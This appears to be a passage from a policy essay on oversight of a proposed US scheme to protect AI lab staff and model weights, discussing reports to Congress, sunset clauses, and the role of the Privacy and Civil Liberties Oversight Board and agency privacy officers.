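Reports to Congress can be partly public. Campus Technology reports that on 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain the model review in an unclassified document, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal. A yearly report on protection could have the same two parts, with statistics in the public part and names in the classified annex. The intelligence committees could then check whether the published statistics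 were accurate.

Officials may fail to report. De Mooy suggests that persistent failure to report should trigger an expiry date, so that the scheme ends unless Congress renews it. Congress has used expiry dates to force debates about surveillance powers, and has added limits when renewing them. But a deadlocked Congress could let protection lapse while people were still in danger. To prevent this, the law could stop the office from taking new cases after the expiry date but let existing protection run for another six months.

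### The privacy board

Frazier suggests that the government consult the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board when designing a protection programme, and asks for some transparency and a clear line of accountability. The board is an independent agency that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No more than three of its five members can belong to the same party, and they have security clearances and can ask agencies for secret records. They would be well placed to advise on how long an office should keep an engineer's travel plans, or whether a lab may send that office the names of protesters.

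The board may not be able to do it, however. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member when the law requires three for a quorum. A judge ruled for two of the removed members that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold in the summer. It is unclear whether the board has since regained a quorum. Without one, the remaining members and staff can offer advice, but the board cannot make formal decisions.

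The board's legal remit is another obstacle. Congress told it to review what the government does to protect the country from terrorism. That might include a scheme to protect AI staff from violent extremists, but protecting model weights from Chinese spies is harder to fit in. Congress could widen the remit in the law that sets up the protection scheme. It would also have to fill the board's seats. If a president could remove members for an unwelcome report, they would be poor judges of whether he was using protection to reward his friends.

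Homeland Security and the NSA have privacy officers who could start work on the scheme's design immediately. They know how their agencies keep records, but they would be criticising the plans of people they work for. Publishing their advice before the scheme began would let outsiders check whether the agencies had followed it.
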